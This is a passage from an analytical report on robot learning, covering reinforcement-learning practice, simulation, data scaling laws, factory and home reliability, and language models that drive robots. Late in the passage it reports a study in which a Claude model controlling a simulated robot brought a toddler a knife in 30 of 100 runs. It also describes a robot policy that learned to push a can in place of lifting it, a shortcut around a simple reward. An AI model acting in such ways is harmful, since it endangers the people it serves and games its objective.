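Humanoid makes the most ambitious claim. The company's target is 99.9% success at human speed or faster, and it says that more robot time alone should close the remaining gap. It reports results for three tasks on its two-armed robot:

| Task | Practice | Success before and after | Successes per hour before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move bearing rings from a bin to a conveyor | 5 days | 60% → 67% of grasps | 291 → 412 rings |
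| Hand a bottle to a person | 3 days | 80% → 98% | 85% increase |
| Lift a tote (storage box) with both arms | 4 days | 77.6% → 98.9% | 122 → 279 totes |

These are large gains, but the company reported them itself and doesn't say how many test attempts or robots they involved. The claim about predictable progress rests on one plot for one task. In simulation, success rises with training until it reaches 100%. The real robot's curve follows the simulated one closely but ends earlier.

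The curve is missing its most important part, the rise from 98.9% to 99.9%, which would require another elevenfold cut in failures. The remaining failures may have rarer causes that take longer to practise. As with the language models that Cheng and colleagues trained, a good fit to early training doesn't establish how later training will go. Humanoid could test its claim with about 3,000 attempts, which would take about 11 hours at 279 totes an hour. If none failed, the result would support a success rate of 99.9%.

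The company's method of measuring progress is better than its forecast. It uses the old policy for about 10% of attempts during training. This gives a baseline under the same conditions, which separates learning from changes in the environment in a way that a simple before-and-after comparison can't. In one run, the average reward rose from about 0.6 to 0.75, but the old policy improved just as much, so the environment had become easier and RL had added nothing.

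Part of the higher throughput comes from running the policy faster than the demonstrations, and RL makes that speed usable. Without practice at the higher speed, the arm starts to pull away before the gripper has closed. Humanoid therefore raises the speed in steps. In one example, a 25% increase cut the average reward from about 0.8 to 0.4, and RL restored it before the next increase.

### How much of the gain came from the method

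The trials differ in how well they separate the method from everything else. For each one, the table gives the closest available comparison.

| Trial | Held fixed | Changed | Robot practice per task | Human help | Compute for RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECAP, Amin and colleagues | Robot, task and practice data | RL method and pretraining | 600 to about 1,900 attempts | Labels, resets and often corrections | Not reported, but retrains the whole VLA |
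| RL Token, Xu and colleagues | Starting VLA and amount of data | RL method | 15 minutes to 5 hours | Labels, corrections and choosing when to switch | Not reported, but trains only small networks |
| EXPO-FT, Dong and colleagues | Starting VLA, demonstrations and practice time | RL added to imitation | 14 to 35 minutes | Reward rules, corrections and some resets | Two H200 chips |
| VLAC, Zhai and colleagues | Robot and task | Practice data and training | Up to 200 attempts | Optional guidance | – |
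| SOLE-R1, Schroeder and colleagues | Learning algorithm and random start | Reward model, including its size and data | – | No labels or demonstrations | Runs an 8-billion-parameter judge |
| KinetIQ Ascend, Humanoid | Robot, task and conditions | Practice data, training and speed | 3 to 5 days | Definition of success | Not reported |

EXPO-FT gives the clearest evidence for its method, because HG-DAgger had the same practice time and human corrections and still failed about a quarter of the time. RL Token also makes a fairly well-controlled comparison, but it covers only one task and mainly shows a gain in speed. RECAP's method probably accounts for a good part of the gain on T-shirts and shorts, but on the other tasks its effect is mixed with that of expert corrections. The results for VLAC and KinetIQ Ascend show that practice worked, but not how much better these methods are than other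 ways of using the same robot time.

None of these gains required a larger pretraining run, so this kind of practice could continue if chips stopped improving, though it depends on the data and compute already used to train the VLAs. Humanoid also expects its robots to keep learning after customers start using them. The robots would gather more experience as the company sells more of them, but the improvement would then come partly from customers buying robots rather than from better methods.

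#### What carried over to new objects and tasks

Most of the success rates are for the task the robot practised. Xu and colleagues and Dong and colleagues varied the starting positions but didn't test new objects or tasks. Amin and colleagues had a robot fold unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours, which suggests some transfer, but they give no success rate for it. SOLE-R1 could judge tasks and robots absent from its training data, but each robot policy still had to learn its own task from scratch.

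Humanoid is the only one to report how much practice with one object improved performance with others. After practising only with water bottles, the robot handed over 40% more snack cans per hour and 13% more small bags. The cans are shaped somewhat like bottles, while the bags need a different grip. Both objects had appeared in the original demonstrations, so the result shows that practice improved an existing skill, not that the robot could handle new objects. The ring task gave a similar result. The robot practised only picking up rings but could also carry them to the conveyor at the higher speed.

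How much robots can learn from this kind of practice depends largely on how well skills transfer between tasks. If every task needed separate practice, a thousand tasks would take about 320 hours at the average pace of EXPO-FT, not counting demonstrations, resets and writing reward rules. At four days each, as with the totes, they would take 11 years of robot time.

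## Studies of simulated practice and data scaling in robotics

Developers can avoid years of physical practice by simulating it on chips, or by pretraining on data varied enough that a new task needs little practice. But simulation uses more compute and pretraining uses more data, so robot learning may be another form of scaling rather than an alternative to it.

### How simulation turns compute into practice

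A simulator is a program that calculates how a robot and the objects around it move. It produces the image the robot's camera would see, the policy responds with a movement, and the simulator calculates the result and checks whether the task has succeeded. Nobody has to reset the objects or judge the attempt, and collisions break nothing. A physical robot taking ten steps a second would need 83 hours for three million steps, not counting resets, while a thousand simulated copies running at the same speed would need five minutes.

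Simulated practice is useful only if it transfers to real robots, and for walking it often does. Ai, Dai and colleagues trained one policy on about 1,000 computer-generated robots, including humanoids and machines with four or six legs, and it then controlled real robots without further training. Walking tolerates small errors because if a foot lands a centimetre from where the simulator predicted, the policy can correct for it on the next step. A policy that works for a thousand simulated bodies will probably also work for a real one whose weight or friction differs a little from the simulation.

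Handling objects is less forgiving because, as Goldberg notes, contact and friction are extremely hard to measure and model. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Cloth is harder still because it can crumple into so many shapes.

### SimpleVLA-RL and the "pushcut"

In *SimpleVLA-RL*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language-action model (VLA) in simulation with GRPO, a method widely used to train language models to reason. Instead of an answer checker, the simulator scores each attempt, giving 1 for success and 0 for failure. If all the attempts in a group succeed or all fail, the program discards the group and samples again, because the policy would learn nothing from it.

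They tested the method on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tasks such as putting a wine bottle on a rack:

| Demonstrations per task | Imitation only | Imitation, then RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.9% | 96.9% |
| 50 | 91.0% | 99.1% |

With RL, the other 49 demonstrations added only about two percentage points, so compute had replaced nearly all the human data, but not the first demonstration. RL failed completely when the starting model never succeeded, and achieved little when the model succeeded less than 5% of the time.

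RL also raised success on all nine tasks that Li and colleagues had left out of training. Imitating more demonstrations of the training tasks raised success on only one of the nine and reduced it to zero on several.

In one task, the robot had to move a can next to a pot. Every demonstration showed it grasping the can, lifting it and putting it down, but after RL the robot pushed the can across the table instead. Li and colleagues call this shortcut a "pushcut". The pushcut is better evidence of new behaviour than the language-model studies offer, because the researchers know what the demonstrations contained, although the model's earlier training on other robot data may have included pushing. It also shows a weakness of simple rewards, since a reward for the can's final position does not encourage the robot to lift it, even if a user would prefer that.

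The gains partly carried over to real robots. Li and colleagues trained policies for four tasks entirely in simulation and tested each 50 times on physical arms. RL raised average success from 17.5% to 38.5%. The robot stacked bowls in 70% of attempts, up from 38%, but picked up a bottle in only 14%, up from zero. The bottle falls over if the arm is slightly misaligned on the first try.

### Keeping simulated practice close to reality

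Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, reduced this loss by mixing in real data. They recorded 20 to 50 real demonstrations of each of four tabletop tasks and used software to generate 1,000 simulated ones from them. The policy first learned to imitate both sets. It then practised in simulation, with training that minimized

total loss = RL loss in simulation + β × imitation loss on real demonstrations

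The second term penalizes the policy for drifting from movements that worked on the real robot, and β sets the penalty's strength. The table gives average success on the real robot for two VLAs, the open model OpenVLA and Physical Intelligence's π0.5.

| Model | Real demonstrations only | Real and simulated demonstrations | Both, then RL in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 9.1% | 40.0% | 64.0% |
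| π0.5 | 26.7% | 45.9% | 66.1% |

RL therefore raised average success by 24 percentage points for OpenVLA and 20 for π0.5. These averages are uncertain. Two-thirds of the gain for π0.5 came from opening a drawer, where success rose from 10% to 65%, and Shi and colleagues tested each method on that task only 20 times.

Real data was essential. π0.5 succeeded at picking up and placing objects 81.3% of the time with the full method, but only 6.3% without real demonstrations. Training in simulation with many table and background textures, a common way to prepare a policy for reality, gave 10.9%. The simulated demonstrations also mattered, because without them the policy had learned almost nothing after more than three million steps of simulated practice.

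The method also saved human effort. On the drawer task, policies trained with RL matched or outperformed imitation policies trained on many more real demonstrations, up to 200. But someone had to build the simulation for each task, and the simulator handled only rigid objects, so a robot could not have learned to fold laundry this way. Robots trained with RECAP learned to do that through physical practice.

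### Variety matters more than repetition

Developers who rely on real demonstrations can get more from them by varying the setting. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), researchers at Tsinghua University and two Shanghai institutes recorded more than 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran more than 15,000 tests on a real robot. They scored each attempt between 0 and 1 and found that the shortfall from a perfect score followed a power law:

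1 − score = a × N⁻ᵇ

N is the number of training environments, each with a different object, and a and b are fitted constants. Additional demonstrations in the same environment soon stopped helping, and the researchers recommend about 50 per environment. Robots trained on data from 32 environments succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts with unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar places. In one afternoon, four people collected enough data for two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger.

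Greater reliability takes far more data. The robot scored 0.93 at placing a computer mouse on its pad after training in 32 environments. The researchers predicted that a score of 0.99 would require 1,191 environments, though they did not test this. On that prediction, shrinking the gap to a perfect score from 0.07 to 0.01 would take about 37 times as many environments. Each halving of the gap would take nearly four times as many.

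Reaching the first 90% with so little effort also depended on a large earlier training run, in which other researchers had pretrained the policies' vision network on images. When the Tsinghua group trained the same network from scratch, the score for pouring water fell from 0.90 to 0.03. A larger vision network helped, while a larger network for generating movements did not. The study tested generalization only to new places and objects, and the researchers expected that generalizing to new tasks would require data from thousands of tasks.

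### GEN-0, GEN-1 and half a million hours of data

The robotics company Generalist has collected data on roughly that scale. In November 2025, its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* described a model pretrained on 270,000 hours, or about 31 years, of recordings of people handling objects in thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. The company was adding more than 10,000 hours a week.

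Generalist found that the model's error in predicting the next movement fell with the amount of pretraining data, again along a power law. Larger datasets also required larger models. A model with 1 billion parameters stopped improving, while one with 7 billion kept improving. The Tsinghua researchers found that prediction error often doesn't track success on a real robot, but in Generalist's blind tests on real robots, more pretraining data also led to more successes.

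Generalist concluded that data quality and diversity matter more than volume. Its published comparison of eight datasets supports this only weakly, because it leaves out the datasets' sizes and the prediction errors differ by less than 5%.

In April 2026 the company released GEN-1, which it had pretrained on more than half a million hours of data. Generalist reports that average success rose from 64% with GEN-0 to 99%, with about one hour of robot data for each task. These averages match the three tasks for which it gives separate results:

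| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service a robot vacuum cleaner | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Fold a box | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Pack a phone | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The company chose the tasks, and it acknowledges that GEN-1 doesn't reach 99% on everything it has tried.

More data probably explains only a small part of the improvement. The dataset grew about 1.9-fold, while failures fell from 36% to 1%. If failures fell with data as steeply as in the Tsinghua study, 1.9 times the data would have reduced them only to about 26%, though this estimate is rough because the two kinds of data differ. Generalist also lists more compute, better pretraining, RL on the robot's own experience, human guidance and new ways of running the model. It doesn't report how much each contributed, so GEN-1 can't show how far better methods replaced scale.

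Compute does not seem to have been the main constraint. Generalist said its training system for GEN-0 could process 6.85 years of recordings in a day. At that speed, it needs about four hours to process the new data collected in a week.

### The Toyota comparison

In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues (2025) at the Toyota Research Institute ran a much stricter test of whether pretraining helps. They pretrained a policy on about 1,700 hours of robot data, then used 1,800 physical trials and more than 47,000 simulated ones to compare it with policies of the same network design that each learned a single task from scratch. In the physical trials, the testers didn't know which policy they were watching, and every policy started from the same arrangement of objects.

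Pretraining helped most clearly when the researchers then fine-tuned the model on the task at hand. On five long physical tasks absent from pretraining, such as coring and slicing an apple, the fine-tuned model completed significantly more of the steps than the single-task policies in four tasks and succeeded significantly more often in two. On 16 simulated tasks from the pretraining data, it did significantly better than the single-task policies on 3 under normal conditions and on 10 when conditions changed.

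The largest saving was in data for new tasks. When the robot set a breakfast table, a pretrained model fine-tuned on 15% of the demonstrations got further through the task than a single-task policy trained on all of them. *Data from* (2026), the team's raw results, lists 229 demonstrations for this task, so 15% is about 34. In simulation, the pretrained model needed less than 30% of the data to match the single-task policies.

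Without fine-tuning, however, the pretrained model did not consistently beat the single-task policies. Pretraining therefore reduces the data needed to teach a robot a new task, but the robot still has to be taught. If a task needs 10 hours of data from scratch and 2.5 hours after pretraining, the savings match the 1,700 hours of pretraining data after about 230 tasks.

Barreiros and colleagues also give reasons to distrust smaller studies. With 50 trials, the uncertainty in a success rate is typically 20 to 30 percentage points wide, so many robotics papers may be measuring noise. Details such as how researchers rescale the data can matter more than a new architecture or algorithm, and the Toyota team found an error of this kind in its own pretraining after the tests. *StarVLA-α* (2026) reports that a simple output network attached to a strong vision-language model performs well without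 many of the complex techniques that robotics researchers use. Some apparent progress in robot learning methods may therefore come from better pretrained models or more careful data handling.

### How quickly the data gap could close

Goldberg estimated a 100,000-year data gap. Developers had collected about one year of robot data in under a year, and Goldberg made the deliberately absurd forecast that at that rate a general-purpose robot would arrive in 100,000 years. Goldberg expects data to produce such robots eventually but doubts that investors will wait. The Robot Report describes a companion article in which roboticists debate whether to focus on collecting data or on conventional engineering.

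The rate of data collection has since risen a lot. Generalist's half a million hours amount to about 57 years of data, and collecting 10,000 hours a week adds about 59 more each year. At that pace, reaching 100,000 years of data would still take about 1,700 years. If the total doubled every year, it would take about 11 years. Nobody knows whether a general-purpose robot needs that much data, and GEN-1 learned at least some tasks well with far less.

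Cheaper recording made much of this growth possible. Generalist pretrained GEN-1 on recordings from people who wore low-cost devices as they worked, without any robot data. The news report *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* describes the devices as pincers that capture small movements and images. This weakens Dettmers's claim that physical data cost too much to collect, although Generalist hasn't published its cost per hour.

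Ordinary recordings of people may be less useful on their own. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) found that adding human data helped only when the model had already learned from sufficiently varied robot data. In that case, the human data nearly doubled performance in situations that appeared only in the human recordings. Generalist's pincers may avoid this requirement because they move more like a robot's gripper than a bare hand does.

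Goldberg favors collecting data from robots that already do paid work. Human operators assist Waymo's taxis and Ambi's package sorters when they have trouble, and the robots' recordings help improve the next version. Both companies started before they had enough data to learn everything. They combine learned models with conventional programs, which engineers can write from known geometry and physics, for jobs such as planning collision-free movements. These programs reduce how much a robot has to learn from data, but engineers have to build them, and the robots gather data mostly about the work they already do.

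### Brooks on the missing sense of touch

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks (2025) argues that more data won't be enough if it is the wrong kind. Brooks is a roboticist whose companies developed the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the Baxter factory robot. Brooks's current company sells wheeled warehouse robots, so it competes with humanoid makers for investment.

The argument starts from the success of large-scale learning in speech recognition, image recognition and language models. In each case, engineers first turned the raw signal into a form suited to the task. Speech systems, for example, use methods from telephone engineering that preserve what a human listener needs. People have long known how to record sound, images and words, but they have no comparable way to record, transmit and replay touch.

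A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetized, she fumbled and dropped matches and took about four times as long. The experiment shows how much touch helps, but she still lit a match using sight and the remaining feeling in her hand and muscles.

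Brooks concludes that companies such as Figure and Tesla can't produce human dexterity by training humanoids mainly on video, as they planned. Some later evidence supports this. *T-Rex* (2026) tested robots on 12 delicate tasks, including dealing cards and screwing in a light bulb. The best existing method, a model pretrained on a large set of first-person recordings, still failed at precise adjustments of contact. The researchers judged touch critical for such tasks. But simply feeding touch signals into an existing VLA could make it worse, so robots need new training methods as well as new sensors.

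Other results suggest that robots can do more without rich touch data than Brooks expected. Brooks agrees with a colleague's estimate that robots trained on demonstrations are precise to within about 1–3 centimetres. Xu and colleagues' robot learned through practice to insert an Ethernet plug, which requires much finer control. Wearable devices may also capture some of the benefit of touch even if they don't measure it, because the wearer can feel an object resist and the recorded movements reflect that. None of these robots comes close to the general dexterity that Brooks has in mind.

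### Which routes still depend on exponential growth

Steady improvement from collecting more varied data clearly requires exponentially more of it. Under the Tsinghua power law, halving the shortfall in performance every year requires nearly four times as many environments each year. Pretraining on human recordings reduces the data needed for each new task, but GEN-0's results imply that steadily improving the pretrained model also requires exponentially more recordings, and larger models to learn from them. Deployed robots can supply data cheaply, but the amount they supply grows exponentially only if the number of robots does too.

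Training in simulation reduces the need for real-world data but takes more compute. This suits robotics better than it would suit a language-model developer whose chip supply had stopped growing, because robot models still use so little compute. The simulators' accuracy is a more serious limit than compute, since extra compute doesn't correct a wrong estimate of friction.

Several methods reduce the need for data or compute. Recording 50 demonstrations in each of many places, instead of hundreds in a few, requires little extra computing. Conventional engineering removes parts of the problem that a robot would otherwise have to learn. Physical practice can make a robot reliable at a single task in minutes or days, although the total robot time still rises with the number of tasks. RL after a few demonstrations saves human work, but it takes more compute when done in simulation.

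These savings are mostly one-time gains. A developer who needs a quarter as much data for each task can teach four times as many tasks with the same budget, but needs another fourfold reduction to quadruple the number of tasks again.

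## Reliability of learned robots in factories and homes

Customers need a robot that not only learns a task quickly but keeps doing it correctly, with unfamiliar objects and without an engineer standing by. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (February 2026) assessed for Epoch AI how close robots had come to this. They graded 14 tasks, using the best robot they could find for each. They excluded scripted and remote-controlled machines, which make up most industrial robots.

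| Grade | Evidence required | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Only fragments of the task | Cooking simple meals, assembling IKEA furniture |
| Significant limits in lab | Individual skills under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
| Validated in lab | Most of the skills, with reasonable reliability | Handling packages on a conveyor, folding laundry, tidying a bedroom |
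| Pilot deployment | Real use in a limited area or role | Carrying a person through a building, delivering food |
| Production deployment | Commercial use with proven value | Warehouse picking, underwater navigation |

Only one of the eleven object-handling tasks, warehouse picking, had reached production. All three navigation tasks, which tolerate larger errors, were at least in pilot use.

### Picking, plugging and folding

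Warehouse picking works partly because companies can design the warehouse around the robot. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, moves items between storage pods and compartments at close to human speed. It operates in an area without people and calls for help with the few items it can't handle. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do, but an employee has to bring it to the right place. After interviewing roboticists, Rivière and Denain estimated that reliability in such warehouses is above 99%, and possibly 99.9%.

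Cable insertion got a much lower grade because the test was demanding. The robot had to connect three kinds of cable inside a cramped computer case, and the computer then had to start. No robot had attempted this. In one study a robot inserted four kinds of rigid connector without a failure, but it worked in open space and took 27 seconds for each. Yet the battery maker CATL already had humanoids plugging flexible cables into battery packs, and claimed 99% reliability at human speed. A factory can use a robot that repeats one version of a skill long before any robot can perform the skill in general.

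Laundry shows the same split. DYNA Robotics' robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human help. In a commercial laundry, DYNA's robot folded over 200,000 towels for ten clients in three months. Household laundry is more varied. Physical Intelligence reported a 95% success rate folding T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items such as jeans, and nobody had deployed a robot commercially for the full range of ordinary clothes.

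Rivière and Denain therefore concluded that transfer was the main bottleneck. Most demonstrations used a robot fine-tuned for one task in one setting. A purpose-built machine will usually outperform a robot that can do only one task. Homes also change constantly, and owners won't want to retrain a robot after buying new pans. Laundry and tidying were the only household tasks with good evidence of transfer. For example, Physical Intelligence's robot could fold 50 unfamiliar items in a new home.

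Robots can succeed at a task in a demonstration without being able to do it reliably, as results from a set of household challenges called the Robot Olympics show. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the creator of the challenges says Physical Intelligence's robots used a key and spread peanut butter relying only on cameras. He had expected both tasks to need force sensors, so the result counts somewhat against Brooks's argument about touch. But Physical Intelligence's average success rate on the challenges was only about 52%, and the company did not show the robot opening a different lock.

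### Google's two robot models of 2026

Google DeepMind has released two major robot models since that assessment. One of them, Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, controls a humanoid's whole body, whereas earlier versions mostly moved the arms and torso. *Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model can adapt to a new robot body in a few hours but is still slow and clumsy at the tasks that need the most dexterity. According to *Google dévoile Gemini Robotics 2, une IA pour robot humanoïde* (Lellouche, 2026), it picked objects off the floor in only 45.7% of attempts and tied a bin bag in 44%.

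Success rates varied widely by robot and task. The website gmagazine lists 36% for screwing in a light bulb and 32% for using a dustpan, both on Apptronik's humanoid Apollo 2 with many-jointed hands. A pair of arms with simple grippers reached 89.6% on precise insertion and 74.2% on general picking and placing. The simpler grippers may have helped, but the tasks also differed.

Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed in November. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Google tested it on more than 200 real tasks, such as tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquids with a pipette. Success rates were 30–100% higher than an earlier baseline's, depending on the type of task, and the robots worked 20–30% faster. These gains are relative, so a 30% gain on a task that used to succeed half the time would raise its success rate to 65%.

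Some individual gains were much larger. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), another Chinese report, gives three examples:

| Task | Baseline | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Close the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Take down a hanging mug and put it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Sweep rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |

Gemini Robotics 2 had already managed 32% on a dustpan task in July, so the zero in the last row must come from an older model or a different set-up, and the table doesn't show four months of progress. The test also compares finished models, so it can't separate the effect of better methods from that of more data or compute. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, claims "human-level dexterity", which is hard to reconcile with a robot that fails almost half the time with a dustpan.

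#### The trial at Mercedes-Benz

The best-known result comes from active Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robot Apollo 2 took metal brackets from bulk bins in the order the line needed them and placed them in sorted containers, succeeding 96% of the time. One Gemini model tracked the overall job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands.

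Google has not disclosed how long the trial lasted, how many attempts it included or how fast the line ran, as 凤凰网 points out. The success rate is much less certain if there were few attempts. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be from 80% to almost 100%, whereas with 960 successes in 1,000 attempts, the range would be about 95–97%.

News reports describe the robot as working autonomously but don't include the number of human interventions or whether it learned through RL. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) reports that Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said a few weeks of post-training had improved performance significantly and that performance dropped only slightly on the real line. Post-training can mean more imitation, RL or both. The trial is good evidence that a general robot model can do useful factory work after brief adaptation, but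 its results can't be credited to learning by practice.

### What 96% means on a production line

One commenter quoted by 智东西 remarked that on an assembly line the other 4% is what matters. Suppose a robot makes 60 attempts an hour:

failures per hour = 60 × (1 − success rate)

| Success rate | Failures per hour | Average time between failures | Failures per eight-hour shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 2.4 | 25 minutes | 19 |
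| 99% | 0.6 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 5 |
| 99.9% | 0.06 | 17 hours | 0.5 |
| 99.99% | 0.006 | 1 week | 0.05 |

If a robot attempts one task a minute and a person needs five minutes to deal with each failure, a robot that succeeds 96% of the time takes up 12 minutes of that person's time every hour. One attendant could look after at most five such robots. At a 99.9% success rate, the same attendant could in principle look after 200.

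The meaning of the 96% reported for Mercedes also depends on what counts as an attempt. If the figure applies to single brackets and failures are independent, the robot would fill a container of ten correctly only 66% of the time. If it applies to whole containers of ten, then under the same assumption the robot would handle each bracket correctly 99.6% of the time and fail about a tenth as often per bracket as in the first case.

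Raising the success rate from 96% to 99.9% means cutting failures 40-fold. Collecting more varied demonstrations looks like an inefficient way to do that. Under the Tsinghua power law, it would take roughly 900 times as many training environments, although that study measured success differently. Practice on the specific task looks more efficient, since Dong and colleagues got perfect scores after minutes of it.

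Another option is to have the robot detect its failures and try again. If it caught every failure and the second attempt was as likely to succeed as the first, a 96% success rate would rise to 99.8% without further training. If it caught half of them, the rate would rise only to 98%. Second attempts also tend to fail for the same reason as the first, such as a bracket wedged in a corner.

Current models are not very good at judging their own progress. gmagazine reports that Gemini Robotics ER 2, the progress-tracking model in the July release, correctly identified which fifth of a task a video frame came from only 57.4% of the time. Detecting a clear failure at the end of a task may be easier.

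How reliable a robot needs to be also depends on the consequences of failure. A badly folded towel can be folded again, while a missing bracket may stop a production line or leave a defect in a car. In homes, a robot can also fail by doing exactly what it tried to do, if that action is harmful. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) had Claude models control a simulated robot in everyday situations. The smallest model they name, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. They designed the scenarios to expose failures, so real rates would be lower, but an ordinary success rate might count delivering the knife as a success.

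### Language models that control robots

General models such as Claude and GPT-6 Astra have become surprisingly good at controlling robots, though they were not built for it. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested several on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, a model got five practice episodes and was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. It could keep only the notes and code it had written.

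GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, compared with 43 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 41 for GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra succeeded in every episode of four tasks, which were playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart from a conveyor, and walking. The other models also succeeded in every walking episode. On the remaining tasks, Astra succeeded in 21 of 60 episodes. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

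新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a similar pattern in another simulated test, RoboColiseum. Four general models beat specialized robot policies at following instructions and understanding space, but all four did worse than a specialized policy at physical tasks such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognized a pot but gripped it awkwardly, then lifted it properly once told to hold the handles.

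The results also depend on what the language model has to control. In tests before Astra's release, Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they drove a robot's joints directly but did much better when they supervised a pretrained controller.

Speed is the most obvious obstacle to practical use. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that Astra briefly led a benchmark ahead of specialized models such as π0.5, but pauses for seconds at a time while it computes its next movement. Runs in one set of RoboColiseum tests averaged more than half an hour. Astra is also far too large to run on board a robot. Researchers Williams interviewed disagreed about whether a single large model will eventually replace specialized ones or robots will always need a small, fast model of their own.

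A robot maker that uses Astra gets a better robot without collecting any robot data, which weakens Dettmers's argument that physical data cost too much. But the improvement comes from frontier language models, whose training compute has grown quickly. If that growth slowed, these improvements in robots would probably slow too. Each robot would also occupy scarce chips whenever its model was reasoning.

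Some of the ability comes from methods that need less computing power. The models in the Artificial Analysis test learned from practice by writing notes and code, with no retraining. In RoboColiseum, Astra put blocks into a box in all four layouts when it had a record of its earlier actions, but in only two without it. Developers can improve this kind of memory and feedback on the chips they already have, though a weaker model would presumably benefit less.

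### Whether the unsolved tasks are worth automating

Dettmers argues that specialized machines already do the valuable factory work and that the remaining tasks are worth little. If so, better robots matter less to the economy. Rivière and Denain describe a similar view, in which manufacturers have already divided their work into narrow tasks for machines and thinking for people, and few jobs are still limited by dexterity. They find it hard to name a use for a robot that can put earphones into one case or open one lock.

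Paying customers are evidence against the strong version of the claim. Ten businesses used DYNA's robots to fold towels, a task similar to Dettmers's examples of sewing sleeves and unloading a dishwasher. Retailers pay for robots that unload boxes, and *China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics* (Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki, June 2026) says that Unitree's G1 humanoids were finally entering viable deployments. Small manufacturers that can't justify a custom assembly line could also use more general robots.

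Market figures are weaker evidence. The warehouse robotics market is worth $10–15 billion and is growing 15–20% a year, but most of Amazon's more than one million robots have limited autonomy, so we can't infer much about the value of learned skills from the market's size. The $10 billion market for cleaning and mowing robots is more informative, because people buy these machines even though each does only one simple job.

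Rivière and Denain think a $20,000 robot that handled laundry and cleaning with more than 90% reliability would open up a large consumer market. A household that pays a cleaner $175 a week would recover the price in a little over two years. Other households would mostly gain free time, which is harder to value. Dettmers may have a point about the dishwasher, since a robot that only unloads dishwashers is probably a poor purchase at that price. If the same robot also did the laundry and tidied the bedroom, its price would be spread over all of that work. The value of solving the remaining tasks therefore depends largely on how well robot learning transfers between tasks.

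Slow robots can still be worth buying. Figure's humanoid sorted packages at about a quarter of an average worker's speed, so a robot running 20 hours a day would sort as many packages as a person does in five. Rivière and Denain put its price at $130,000. If it lasted five years, it would cost about $3.60 an hour, or $14 for the work a person does in an hour, before maintenance, electricity and supervision. Supervision could easily be the largest of these added costs, because the robot was only about 95% accurate in that demonstration.

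A robot's performance doesn't show how widely it has been adopted. Vulcan worked at nearly human speed in 2025 but was officially in a beta phase, and Google has so far offered Gemini Robotics 2.5 only to its robotics partners. Generalist's GEN-1 reached 99% on selected tasks, but that doesn't show that anyone has found it worth buying. In construction, demand is clear because the United States is short of hundreds of thousands of skilled building workers, but building sites change too much for current robots to do more than individual steps such as bricklaying and demolition.

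## Forecasts checked against what happened

Over the past two years, most forecasters underestimated AI in mathematics, coding and other digital work. Predictions about robots and self-driving cars have more often come true late or not at all. Pessimists about digital work may have given software too little weight, but there are other explanations.

### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

The broadest check is *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, by the writer Benjamin Todd (2026). It compares 18 months of progress with predictions by AI experts, company leaders, the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events. Todd also scored his own forecasts, some of which he had made as a member of the forecasting panel LEAP.

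| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
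| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

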